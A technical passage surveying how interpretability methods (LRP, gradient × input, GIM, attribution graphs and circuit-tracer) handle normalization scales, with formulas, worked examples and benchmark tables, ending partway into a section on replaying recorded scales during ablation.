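Attribution patching works with either an ordinary gradient or one that treats the normalization scales as constants. Another family of methods always changes the gradient to make the input scores add up to the output. Normalization makes this impossible with ordinary gradients.

### Relevance and conservation

The family began with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015. LRP treats the output, such as a logit, as a total amount of relevance and divides it among the neurons of each layer in turn, from the last layer back to the input. In a linear layer with outputs $y_j = \sum_i w_{ji} x_i$, each input receives relevance in proportion to what it supplied:

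$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}\, x_i}{y_j}\, R(y_j)$$

For example, if $y = 2x_1 + x_2$ and the inputs are 3 and 4, the output is 10 and the inputs receive 6 and 4. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), the neurons' contributions in every layer sum to the prediction logit. This applies the conservation requirement from the worked example to each layer separately.

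A simpler method, gradient × input, multiplies each input by the output's derivative with respect to it. Ali and colleagues show that this follows the same formula, with $\partial y_j / \partial x_i$ in place of $w_{ji}$. We can therefore check whether it conserves relevance at each kind of layer. A theorem of Euler's makes the check easy: if multiplying all the inputs by a positive number $t$ multiplies the output by $t^k$, then

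$$\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i} = k\,y$$

so the layer passes back $k$ times the relevance it received.

| Operation | $k$ | Relevance passed back |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer without a bias | 1 | All of it |
| Normalization without $\beta$ and $\epsilon$ | 0 | None |
| Product of two linear functions of the input | 2 | Twice as much |

Normalization has $k = 0$, which is why the gradient terms in the worked example cancelled. Attention has no fixed $k$ because its weights come from a softmax. Ali and colleagues found that attention changes the total by an amount that depends on how the attention scores vary together with the token vectors.

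They also compared the sum of the input scores with the output in two trained models. In the one that classified handwritten digits, the sums from gradient × input were almost anticorrelated with the outputs, so larger outputs tended to have smaller sums.

### The rule for normalization

With the scale held constant in the backward pass, as Ali and colleagues propose, LayerNorm is linear, so the LRP rule for linear layers applies:

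$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\left(\delta_{ij} - \frac{1}{n}\right)}{\sum_k x_k\left(\delta_{kj} - \frac{1}{n}\right)}\, R(y_j)$$

The scale itself has disappeared, because it divides both the numerator and the denominator. RMSNorm doesn't subtract a mean, so its rule is even simpler:

$$R(x_i) = R(y_i)$$

In the worked example, the normalized stream is $(1.2, 1.6, 0, 0)$ and the readout is $(1,1,0,0)$, so the first two entries have relevances of 1.2 and 1.6. The rule passes these relevances back to the residual stream unchanged. They are the frozen shares of $a$ and $b$, and they sum to the output, 2.8.

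Nobody has to program the rule itself. Gradient × input gives the same result if the software treats the scale as a constant, which takes one extra call in PyTorch:

```python
centred = x - x.mean(-1, keepdim=True)
scale = (centred.pow(2).mean(-1, keepdim=True) + eps).sqrt()
y = centred / scale.detach()
```

The call to `detach` leaves the forward pass unchanged but cuts the scale's connection to `x` in the computation graph, the library's record for calculating derivatives. The learned weights $\gamma$ and the bias $\beta$ are then applied as usual. Many models compute the whole normalization in a single built-in function, so the researcher has to replace that function with code like this.

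Ali and colleagues detach the attention weights in the same way. The backward pass then has less to compute, and their explanations took 0.012 seconds per sentence instead of 0.017. The scores also matched the output much more closely. The match was not perfect, probably because the biases of linear layers absorb some relevance.

To test whether the scores identify the right words, they replaced every word with an "unknown" token, then restored the real words in order of relevance. A good ranking quickly raises the probability of the correct class. These are the average probabilities for three text datasets:

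| Method | IMDB reviews | SST-2 reviews | Emotions in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.652 |
| Attention weights detached | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.675 |
| Scale detached | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.735 |
| Both detached | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.750 |

On all nine datasets in the study, detaching only the scale gave over three quarters of the improvement from detaching both. But the text models were all versions of BERT, which is small by current standards and normalizes the residual stream itself.

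### Rules for attention and products

When the attention weights are detached, the queries and keys that produced them receive no relevance. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, object that this avoids the problem of explaining attention. Their method also sends relevance through the weights. Where the model multiplies two quantities, such as attention weights and values, it gives each one half of the relevance, which corrects the doubling in the first table.

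For the softmax, they use the rule

$$R(x_i) = x_i\Big(R(s_i) - s_i \sum_j R(s_j)\Big)$$

where $x_i$ is an attention score and $s_i$ the resulting weight. This rule lets some relevance go to a hidden bias term. They argue that a softmax needs one, because it produces equal, nonzero weights even when all its inputs are zero. RMSNorm turns a zero vector into a zero vector, so they see the appeal of decomposing it without a bias. The frozen-scale rule does this, since it returns all the relevance to the entries of the stream.

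*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies the method to time-series forecasting. It describes its efficient version as gradient × input with modified derivatives at nonlinearities, attention and normalization. The calculation still takes one backward pass.

LRP refers to several different calculations. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* notes that early implementations for transformers left out the relevance that passes through MLPs, so two studies that report "LRP" scores may not have measured the same thing. Relevance patching (2025) applies the idea to pairs of prompts by using a gradient with modified rules in the attribution patching formula.

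### A linear map for one input

If we detach every nonlinear factor, the whole model becomes linear for the backward pass. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) does this for Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. These models use linear layers without biases, and each remaining operation has the form $A(x)\,x$, an input-dependent matrix times the input. The matrix contains the scale in RMSNorm, the attention weights in attention, and the gates in the MLPs, and Golden detaches all three.

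The derivatives then form one matrix $J_i$ for each input token. Multiplying each token's embedding by its matrix and adding up the results gives the final vector that the model uses to predict the next token:

$$y = \sum_i J_i\, x_i$$

In double precision, this sum matched the model's actual vector with a relative error below $10^{-13}$. With ordinary derivatives, the result was far from the actual vector. Given the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". For this prompt, Golden found that a few directions in the matrices account for nearly all of their action. Some of these directions decode to plausible next words, including "most" and "first".

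The matrices are valid only for the input that produced them. Freezing the scale in the worked example at $r = (3,4,0,0)$ gives a map that adds the first two entries and divides by 2.5. If we double the stream, the map predicts an output of 5.6, but the output stays at 2.8. The map is also wrong for small changes. If $b$ grows by 1%, it predicts a rise to 2.816, but the output falls to about 2.798.

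A network built only from linear layers and ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero, uses the same matrix for all inputs that activate the same neurons, so a map from one input also works for nearby inputs. In a transformer, however, the frozen matrix $A(x)$ changes with every change in $x$. The true derivative of $A(x)\,x$ includes that change, and detaching removes it. Golden therefore recalculates the matrices for every prompt, which takes about 10 seconds for eight tokens in Llama 3.2 3B.

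An exact reconstruction also doesn't prove that the shares are the only correct ones. Suppose a gated MLP multiplies readings of 3 and 5 to get 15. Holding either reading constant gives all 15 to the other, while AttnLRP gives 7.5 to each. All three splits add up to 15. The choice of what to freeze is less arbitrary for normalization, because all the components share a single scale, but an exact sum alone doesn't justify that choice.

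### Gradient Interaction Modifications

Edin and colleagues freeze the scale for a different reason, which is to exclude the compensation by other components discussed earlier. Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), makes three changes to the backward pass:

- It holds every normalization scale constant.
- It halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. If an input of 3 has weights of 4 and 5, the product is $12 \times 15 = 180$, but gradient × input gives 360.
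- It recalculates the attention weights with a higher softmax temperature, which makes them more even. When two tokens carry the same information, reducing attention to one just moves it to the other, so the ordinary gradient of each attention score is nearly zero. The higher temperature brings in other tokens and keeps the gradient from vanishing.

They evaluated GIM on input tokens with two common measures. Comprehensiveness replaces tokens with blanks, starting with the highest-scoring, and averages the loss of output over all the steps:

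$$\text{Comp} = \frac{1}{N f(x)} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(f(x) - f(x \text{ without the top } i \text{ tokens})\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's output and $N$ is the number of tokens. Higher values are better, because removing important tokens should quickly lower the output. Sufficiency uses the same formula but removes the lowest-scoring tokens first, so lower values are better.

An ablation study removed each of GIM's three changes in turn. These are the results of unfreezing the scale on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles:

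| Model | Comprehensiveness, frozen | Unfrozen | Sufficiency, frozen | Unfrozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.46 |
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.39 |

Across five models and six datasets, unfreezing the scale made sufficiency worse in 29 of 30 cases. It lowered comprehensiveness in 22 cases, raised it in six and left it unchanged in two. Five of the six increases were in Qwen-2.5 3B, the largest from 0.63 to 0.81 on a hate speech dataset. Edin and colleagues don't explain why this model differs from the smaller Qwen-2.5 model. The evidence for freezing is strong on sufficiency but varies by model on comprehensiveness.

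Freezing also accounts for only part of GIM's advantage. Without the halving, comprehensiveness on BoolQ fell from 0.59 to 0.09 in Gemma-2 2B, a bigger drop than unfreezing the scale caused. AttnLRP, which also divides relevance between multiplied quantities, came close to GIM on many datasets. In LLaMA-3.2 1B on BoolQ, comprehensiveness was 0.18 for gradient × input, 0.66 for AttnLRP and 0.69 for GIM. In LLaMA-3.1 8B, AttnLRP was slightly ahead of GIM, at 0.61 against 0.60.

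A frozen scale does well even on tests in which the model recomputes its scales after every removal, probably in part because these tests remove many tokens together. When most of the input is removed, little remains for the normalization to amplify. In the worked example, only the frozen shares added up to the effect of removing both components.

### Scores for circuits

Edin and colleagues also used GIM to find circuits by putting its gradient into the attribution patching formula for connections between components. They tested this method on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which keeps only the highest-scoring connections, replaces the activations on the others with values from another prompt, and measures the logit difference between the right and wrong answers.

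The benchmark's main score, the circuit performance ratio, averages this result over circuits of different sizes. It is 0 for an empty circuit and 1 for a circuit that performs as well as the full model, and it can exceed 1. GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the best version of attribution patching with integrated gradients and 0.93 for ordinary attribution patching.

A score of 2.13 means that the circuits separated the right answer from the wrong one about twice as strongly as the whole model did, measured relative to the empty circuit. A circuit scores higher when it includes components that help the right answer and leaves out those that work against it. A circuit that closely reproduced the model would score about 1. The benchmark's other measure penalizes any distance from the full model's performance, and GIM did about as well on it as attribution patching with integrated gradients.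 Edin and colleagues consider this second measure flawed, partly because it ignores the signs of the scores.

The GIM paper limits its ablation study to input tokens because circuits take more compute. It says the results should carry over to circuits, but the benchmark scores don't show how much of GIM's lead comes from the frozen scale.

### Leave-one-out as a test

Leave-one-out removes a single token, runs the model again and records the change in the output. It needs no rules for dividing relevance and depends only on what the model computes. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses it as the standard for judging LRP.

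Their first objection is that AttnLRP can give different answers for the same function. For example, if a network computes (2 × 3) × 4, dividing the relevance of 24 equally at each multiplication gives 2, 3 and 4 scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), the scores are 12, 6 and 6. Leave-one-out gives each number 24 in both cases, because setting any of them to zero makes the product zero.

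You et al. compared AttnLRP scores from two small image classifiers that had the same weights and differed only in the order of their matrix multiplications. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.79, and neither correlated notably with leave-one-out scores.

They then compared AttnLRP with Ali and colleagues' approach in BERT, measuring each method's correlation with leave-one-out and its separation score. The separation score compares removing the least relevant tokens first with removing the most relevant first, and higher is better.

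| Ranking | SST correlation | SST separation | IMDB correlation | IMDB separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Constant attention weights | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST, holding the attention weights constant more than doubled the correlation with leave-one-out but slightly lowered the separation score. Most of the gain in correlation came from the later layers. Holding the weights constant only in layers 7 to 12 gave a correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.29 for only layers 1 to 6. On IMDB, holding them constant in the last six layers made almost no difference.

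Leave-one-out's ranking had a lower separation score than both LRP methods. The gap was tiny on SST and large on IMDB. On IMDB, however, the separation test removed blocks of 16 tokens while leave-one-out removed single tokens, so the two measurements were less closely matched than on SST.

These experiments changed only the rules for attention, so they don't test the frozen normalization scale. Testing it would require running the same method with and without detaching the scale and comparing both sets of scores with leave-one-out.

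### Why the measures disagree

Suppose a film review contains "wonderful", "excellent" and "funny". Either of the first two is enough to add 8 to a positive sentiment score, but having both adds nothing more. "Funny" adds 2, so the total is 10. Leave-one-out gives 0, 0 and 2, while dividing the credit between the redundant words gives 4, 4 and 2. The two rankings lead to these results:

| Ranking | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
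|---|---|---|
| By leave-one-out | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| By divided credit | 0.60 | 0.47 |

The ranking by divided credit scores better on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, though it disagrees with leave-one-out about which word matters most. A method scores well on leave-one-out if it predicts the effect of removing one word, including any compensation by the remaining words. On comprehensiveness and sufficiency, it can also score well by crediting words that matter as a group. A frozen scale should therefore do better on group removals when rescaling hides the importance of each part, and worse on single removals.

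Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can also disagree, but only if tokens interact. If every token added a fixed amount to the output, the two measures would always sum to $1 + 1/N$, so improving one would improve the other. Suppose four tokens have a joint output of 10. The output is 0 without token A and 4 without token B, while C and D have no effect. The ranking A, C, D, B has a perfect comprehensiveness of 1.0 because removing A first takes the output to 0, but it has a poor sufficiency of 0.7 because B comes last. The ranking B, A, C, D has a lower comprehensiveness of 0.9 but a better sufficiency of 0.5.

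Something similar may have happened in Qwen-2.5 3B. If the unfrozen gradient ranked the few most critical tokens at the top but other useful ones near the bottom, comprehensiveness would rise and sufficiency would get worse, as they did on four of the six datasets. Plotting the output after each removal would show whether the difference arises at the top or the bottom of the ranking.

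## Attribution graphs built on frozen denominators

The methods so far score each component or input token for its effect on the output. An attribution graph also shows how the parts of a model affect each other. For one prompt, it records which internal features raised or lowered which later features, and which features promoted the predicted word. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic built such graphs for an 18-layer research model and for the company's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. To make the influences additive, they hold every normalization scale, which they call a "normalization denominator", at its recorded value.

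### Replacing the MLPs

Single neurons in an MLP are hard to interpret because they often respond to several unrelated concepts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore replace the MLPs with a transcoder, a separately trained network that predicts an MLP's output from its input. A transcoder has a very large number of features, but only a few are active on any token. The preactivation of feature $i$ is the dot product of its input and its encoder vector $e_i$. If the preactivation exceeds a threshold, it becomes the feature's activation $a_i$, and the feature writes $a_i$ times its decoder vector $d_i$. Otherwise the activation is zero.

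In their cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest one for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, of which 88 are active on an average token. Its normalized reconstruction error is about 11.5%. When it replaced all the MLPs, the resulting model's most likely next token matched the original model's on half of the test prompts.

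A match on half the prompts isn't good enough to explain a particular answer, so they build a "local replacement model" for each prompt:

1. Run the original model and record its attention patterns, normalization scales and MLP outputs.
2. Replace each MLP with the transcoder's prediction plus an error term, which is the constant vector that makes up the difference from the true output.
3. Hold the attention patterns and normalization scales at their recorded values.

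On that prompt, every activation and logit now equals the original model's. The graph has a node for each active feature, input token, error term and likely output token. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph explains where the errors come from.

### The weight of an edge

The edge from feature $i$ to a later feature $j$ is the amount that $i$ supplies to the preactivation of $j$:

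$$A_{i \to j} = a_i \sum_{\ell} d_{i,\ell}^{\top}\, J_{\ell \to j}\; e_j$$

Here $d_{i,\ell}$ is the vector that feature $i$ writes at layer $\ell$, and the sum covers the layers from the source up to the one before the target. $J_{\ell \to j}$ is the matrix of derivatives calculated with the gradient blocked at the MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalization scales. It adds up all the linear paths between the two features, which run along the residual stream and through attention heads.

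The frozen scales are inside $J$. Take a feature that writes at a single layer, and fold the fixed linear parts of each normalization into the neighbouring weights. The contributions along the residual stream and through one attention head are then

$$\frac{a_i}{s_j}\; d_i \cdot e_j \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{a_i\, \alpha}{s_h\, s_j}\; (W d_i) \cdot e_j$$

where $\alpha$ is the attention weight and $W$ is the matrix that determines what the head copies. The scale $s_h$ belongs to the source token at the head's normalization, and $s_j$ belongs to the target token at the normalization before the target's MLP. Suppose $a_i = 5$, both dot products are 2, $\alpha = 0.5$, $s_h = 2$ and $s_j = 2.5$. The residual route contributes 4 and the head contributes 1, so the edge has a weight of 5. On another prompt where everything is the same except that $s_j$ is 5, the weight is 2.5.

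In the *Circuit Tracing* formula, the encoder reads the residual stream directly, so $s_j$ disappears from both expressions, and only the normalizations before attention and before the unembedding matter. The MLP's actual input is normalized, so the edges of a transcoder that reads it do depend on $s_j$.

Normalization also affects attempts to describe a model independently of any prompt. *Circuit Insights* (2025) treats normalization as constant for a given input and splits the attribution between two transcoder features into the source's activation and a fixed connection strength, which Ameisen and colleagues call a virtual weight. If a normalization lies between the features, the connection strength is fixed only up to a factor of $1/s_j$, which varies from token to token.

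Freezing the normalization scale gives the graph its most useful property: each feature's preactivation equals the sum of its incoming edges plus constant bias terms. With an ordinary gradient, the contributions to a feature whose input is a normalized vector would sum to zero, as they do at the final normalization. Freezing also saves compute, because one backward pass from a feature gives all its incoming edges.

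The complete graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. They take the absolute values of the edges into each node and divide them by their sum, then measure each node's influence by adding up the strengths of all its paths to the output. The division cancels $s_j$, because all edges into the same node share it. The scales inside attention routes don't cancel, because different edges pass through different tokens and layers. Removing the least influential nodes typically makes the graph ten times smaller while reducing the behaviour it explains by 20%.

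### Influence that has no edge

A graph with frozen scales leaves out any effect that one feature has on another by changing the length of a token's vector. Suppose features A and B write $(3,0,0,0)$ and $(0,4,0,0)$ at the same token, as in the worked example, and a later feature C reads the first entry of the normalized stream. The edge from A to C is 1.2 and the edge from B to C is 0. But removing B raises C's preactivation from 1.2 to 2, so B was suppressing C.

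If C has a threshold of 1.5, it is inactive in the original run and becomes active only when B is gone. The graphs show only active features by default, so C has no node. Ameisen and colleagues describe suppressed features as a general limitation. For example, they found "can't answer" features that the model suppresses when it recognizes a name. A researcher can add an inactive feature to the graph by hand, but with the scales frozen, the edge from B to C would still be zero.

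Pruning makes the omission harder to notice. A transcoder feature that acted like an entropy neuron would have very weak edges to the output tokens, so pruning would probably remove it. The completeness scores that Ameisen and colleagues use don't reveal the omission either, because they compare the influence of features with that of error nodes. A graph without error nodes would get a perfect score even if it missed every effect on the normalization scale.

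Ameisen and colleagues found that the residual stream of their 18-layer model grows exponentially with depth, as it does in GPT-2, so the model has to keep amplifying early information. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" shows this amplification as a path of seven features that all represent Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder collapses that path into features at layer 1. Neither graph has an edge for the growing scale that makes the amplification necessary.

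When two features are at the same token and no attention head carries information between them, the edge is the frozen share and omits the rescaling effect defined earlier. For B and C, the rescaling effect is $-0.8$. Edges corrected for this effect no longer add up to the preactivation, so the corrected values should be reported alongside the graph's original edges and can't replace them.

### Tests by perturbation

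Ameisen and colleagues treat a graph as a set of hypotheses and test it by changing features in the original model. In their usual procedure, constrained patching, they calculate what the MLP outputs in a chosen range of layers would be with a feature changed, fix the outputs at those values, and run the rest of the model. They also fix all attention patterns at their original values, but let the MLPs after the range respond to the change. They don't list the normalization scales among the fixed quantities, and their later explanation of the results implies that the original model recomputes them.

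In one case study, Ameisen and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Their graph shows one route that computes the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. When they reversed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit route weakened, the size estimate stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. This supports the graph's separation of the routes, but it is only weak evidence that the edge weights are right, because such tests check mainly whether groups of features go up or down. The researchers also typically tried several layer ranges and used the one with the largest effect.

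They point out that some of the agreement is automatic. A direct edge describes a linear effect, so a test that fixes the attention patterns and everything else between two features will nearly always confirm it. If there is a normalization between the features, confirmation is guaranteed only if its scale is fixed too. Tests are therefore informative mainly about indirect effects, where one feature changes a second and the second changes a third.

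Two larger tests used 20 prompts and removed every feature in turn. In one, a feature's total influence in the graph was a better predictor of how much removing it changed the output probabilities than its direct edge to the output was, and both were better predictors than its activation. In the other, the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect on the second feature of removing the first. A rank correlation compares only the order of the effects, so it would still be 0.72 if the graph made every effect three times too large. The test also ignored signs, so it couldn't detect when the graph had the wrong sign for an effect.

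In another test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, then compared the direction and size of the resulting changes in the residual stream at each later layer. One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. With every further layer, the match in direction got gradually worse, while the errors in size became, in their words, "catastrophically" bad. They suspect the sizes are wrong because the normalization denominators are missing.

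### Reversing a feature can hide its effect on the scale

In their case studies, Ameisen and colleagues usually multiply a feature's activation by a negative number, since setting it to zero often has too little effect on the output. The choice of multiplier matters for detecting the influence that a frozen scale leaves out. If $c$ is the vector that a feature writes and $r$ is the whole stream, multiplying the feature by $M$ changes the squared scale by

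$$\frac{(M^2 - 1)\,\|c\|^2 + 2(M-1)\; c \cdot (r - c)}{n}$$

At $M = -1$ the first term is zero. Reversing a feature therefore leaves the scale unchanged if its vector is at right angles to the rest of the stream. This is what happens to C when we multiply B by different numbers:

| Multiplier for B | Scale | Preactivation of C | Graph's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
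| 0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| −1 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| −5 | 10.1 | 0.30 | 1.2 |

Reversing B (multiplying it by −1) appears to confirm that B has no effect on C. But removing B shows that it suppresses C, and multiplying it by −5 suppresses C much more. A successful test at −1 is therefore weak evidence that the scale doesn't matter. Repeating the test at 0 and at a larger multiple, and recording the scale each time, would show whether the graph omits an effect.

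### How much of the mismatch comes from the denominators

Besides the denominators, a graph can mispredict the original model because attention patterns change, because the transcoder responds to a change differently from the MLP it replaces, or because features cross their thresholds. When Ameisen and colleagues compared the two models, they froze the attention patterns in both, so changes in attention didn't cause the mismatch. They also let inactive features switch on, so the mismatch doesn't come from fixing the set of active features. The remaining possible causes are the denominators and the transcoder, including any features that it switches on or off at the wrong time.

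The suspicion about the denominators is plausible because normalization limits how strongly a layer can respond. Suppose a change to the stream is perpendicular to it. If the change is a tenth as long as the stream, freezing the scale makes almost no difference. If it is three times as long, the original model rescales the total, so the change reaches the next layer at 0.95 times the usual length of a normalized vector. With a frozen scale, it arrives at 3 times that length. The next layer then tends to produce an oversized output, which makes the following layer's input larger still.

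The figures for the first layer after the change suggest another cause as well. If the squared error is relative to the squared length of the original model's change, a cosine similarity of 0.8 means an error of at least $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, whatever the length of the predicted change. The measured error was about 0.4, so uniformly rescaling the predicted change could hardly have reduced it. Both figures are rounded averages, so this is only a rough check. A frozen scale can also produce errors in direction, because it leaves out the shrinking or growth of everything else in the stream, but the transcoder is at least as likely a source.

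Errors in magnitude were also worse for transcoders with more features. All the replacement models lacked the denominators, so their absence alone can't explain the difference between large and small transcoders. Larger transcoders may have more features that can switch on wrongly, and the frozen scales may let the resulting errors grow.

Changes in attention matter in ordinary use, when the patterns aren't frozen. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a text about "Aunt Sally" with the name "Sally". To stop the model from repeating the name, they had to alter the inputs to roughly 3% to 10% of its attention heads. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many. They think the other heads otherwise compensate by attending where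 they hadn't before. Tests with frozen attention leave out this compensation, so they probably make graphs look more accurate than tests on a freely running model would.

Kamath and colleagues extend the graphs to explain attention itself. They write each attention score as a sum over pairs of features, one from the attending token and one from the attended token. Where the model normalizes the stream before attention, they first pass the feature vectors through a linearized normalization. Each pair's term is then divided by two frozen scales:

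$$\frac{a_i\, a_j\; v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j}{s_q\, s_k}$$

Here $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the features' vectors, $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key weights, and $s_q$ and $s_k$ are the two tokens' scales. This restores many influences that the original graphs lacked, but it still leaves out how a feature that lengthens the attended token's vector weakens every other feature's contribution to the score.

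Ameisen and colleagues don't measure the effect of the denominators separately from that of the transcoder. An experiment could do so by making the same change in four versions of the model, all with frozen attention patterns:

| Version | MLPs | Normalization scales |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | Recomputed |
| 2 | Original | Frozen |
| 3 | Transcoder plus error terms | Recomputed |
| 4 | Transcoder plus error terms | Frozen |

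All four versions give identical results before the change. Afterwards, versions 1 and 2 differ only because of the denominators, since neither uses a transcoder, and versions 1 and 3 differ only because of the transcoder. If the denominators cause most of the errors in length, changes should have nearly the right length in version 3 but not in version 4. Rerunning versions 3 and 4 with the set of active features fixed would show the effect of thresholds, and rerunning version 1 with free attention would show the effect of attention patterns. The experiment should include both small and large changes, because the frozen scale does the most harm when a change is long compared with the residual stream.

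### Replications and the circuit-tracer library

These graphs build on *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), which introduced a way to trace contributions backwards from one transcoder feature to earlier ones. Others have since adopted the frozen denominators along with the rest of the method. For example, *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) fixes the attention patterns, normalization factors and activation functions of Gemma-3-4b-it, which takes both images and text.

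In 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind published a joint replication on open models, reproducing many of the original findings. They highlight three limitations they had encountered since the original paper: transcoders can break up geometric structure in the model's representations, a graph describes only one prompt, and error nodes often block the trace. They don't include frozen normalization, but they do discuss scale in a practical note about GPT-2, whose first token has an unusually large norm. They put an end-of-text token at the start of every prompt and left it out of the attribution.

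*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source Python library that most outside researchers can use to build such graphs. It supports models with up to 14 billion parameters. For each target feature or output token, the library runs one backward pass with stop-gradient operations on the attention patterns, LayerNorm scaling factors and earlier MLP outputs. By default it explains the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if a smaller number already accounts for 95% of the probability.

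The library's tests are less restricted than its graphs. By default, they use iterative patching, which recalculates later features after each change, including features inside the patched range. The library also offers constrained patching and a mode that measures only direct effects. Results from these modes aren't directly comparable, so a study should state which one it used and whether the normalization scales could change.

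In one demonstration, Hanna and colleagues gave Gemma-2 2B the prompt "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in", then multiplied the features for Texas by −4 and raised the features for California to ten times their original values. The most likely answer changed from Austin (44% probability) to Sacramento (30%). Multipliers this large can change the normalization scale considerably, which could make the model more or less confident, but a change in scale alone couldn't single out Sacramento from all the other cities. The result is good evidence for what the features represent, but much weaker evidence for the sizes of the edges.

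In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used the library to study whether Qwen-3 models plan ahead. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter model has active features for "accountant" before it writes "an". Hanna and Ameisen describe the edge weights as exact, conditional on the attention patterns and normalization denominators, and note that the weights ignore what features contribute to either.

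In its experiments, multiplying the planning features by 5 made models choose "an" correctly much more often, while multiplying random active features by 5, as a control, did not. Random features also change the scale, so a change of scale alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. The control would be stronger if the random features had been chosen to change the scale as much as the planning features did.

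### The same method in an image generator

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) applies the method to FLUX.1[schnell], a diffusion transformer that generates images from text. The model starts from random noise and removes it in several steps, running the whole network at each step. Its early blocks keep separate residual streams for the text and the image, and the two streams exchange information only through attention.

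FLUX normalizes its streams with AdaLN, a form of LayerNorm whose weights change from step to step:

$$\text{AdaLN}(x) = m \odot \frac{x - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + b$$

The model calculates the multiplier $m$ and the shift $b$ from the current step and a summary of the prompt. It also calculates a gate, which multiplies the MLP's output before that output is added to the stream. Papers on diffusion models often call $m$ the "scale", but here "normalization scale" means the divisor $\sigma(x)$.

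Mazur and colleagues recompute the mean, which is linear, and freeze $\sigma(x)$. They also save $m$, $b$ and the gate, which involves no approximation because, for a given prompt and step, those values don't depend on the stream. Changing a feature can alter $\sigma(x)$, however, so freezing it leaves out the same kind of influence as in a language model.

The modulation changes between prompts and between steps. A feature can therefore have different edges at two steps, even if its activation and $\sigma(x)$ are the same, because $m$ or the gate has changed. Each graph has nodes for the individual prompt tokens, but it doesn't trace how the prompt's summary affects the image through the modulation, because the summary's effect on the modulation is built into the constants and edge weights.

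As in a language model, the edges add up exactly to the target's preactivation, apart from a constant made up of the biases and shifts. Mazur and colleagues explain the preactivation rather than the activation, so they can also trace why a feature stayed inactive. An image has 1,024 positions at the resolution they use, and a graph for an image feature has about 10,000 nodes, so they sum each feature's contributions over all positions to make the graph readable. The total stays exact because each position's contribution has already been divided by that position's own scale, but positive and negative contributions from different positions can cancel.

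Much more of the model can change in the tests than in the graphs. A graph explains one feature at one position and one step. In a typical test, Mazur and colleagues multiply a feature at all positions and steps, run the rest of the model normally, and look at the finished image. The attention patterns and normalization scales can change in response, as can the outputs of the 38 later blocks that the graphs don't cover.

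For ten of these experiments, annotators judged pairs of images without knowing which one had been altered. One experiment aimed to overcome the model's tendency to give an object its usual colour. Changing features chosen from the graph worked more often than changing the target feature alone. It also destroyed the object less often than changing the same number of features chosen because they were active together with the target. So the graphs are useful for finding features to change. But because the annotators judged only finished images, the experiments don't test individual edge weights and can't show how much freezing the divisor reduces accuracy.

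## Ablation and patching with the scale frozen or recomputed

When a researcher ablates a component or patches an activation, the model by default recomputes every later normalization scale from the altered residual stream. The measured effect therefore includes the changes in those scales. In GPT-2 Small, for example, 14 of a token's 25 normalizations come after a head in the sixth layer.

Rescaling at one normalization changes what the next layer computes. If ablating a head reduces the norm of every token's residual stream by 5%, everything the other components added enters the next layer about 5% larger. An attention score multiplies a query by a key, so the scores that come from those components grow by about 11% (ignoring biases), and attention becomes more concentrated. The heads in that layer output different vectors as a result, which changes the next scale, and so on up to the final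 normalization.

To leave this rescaling out, a researcher can record the scales from the intact run and replay them during the altered one.

### Replaying recorded scales

The full comparison takes four runs:

1. Run the intact model on the prompt and save the scale for every token at every normalization.
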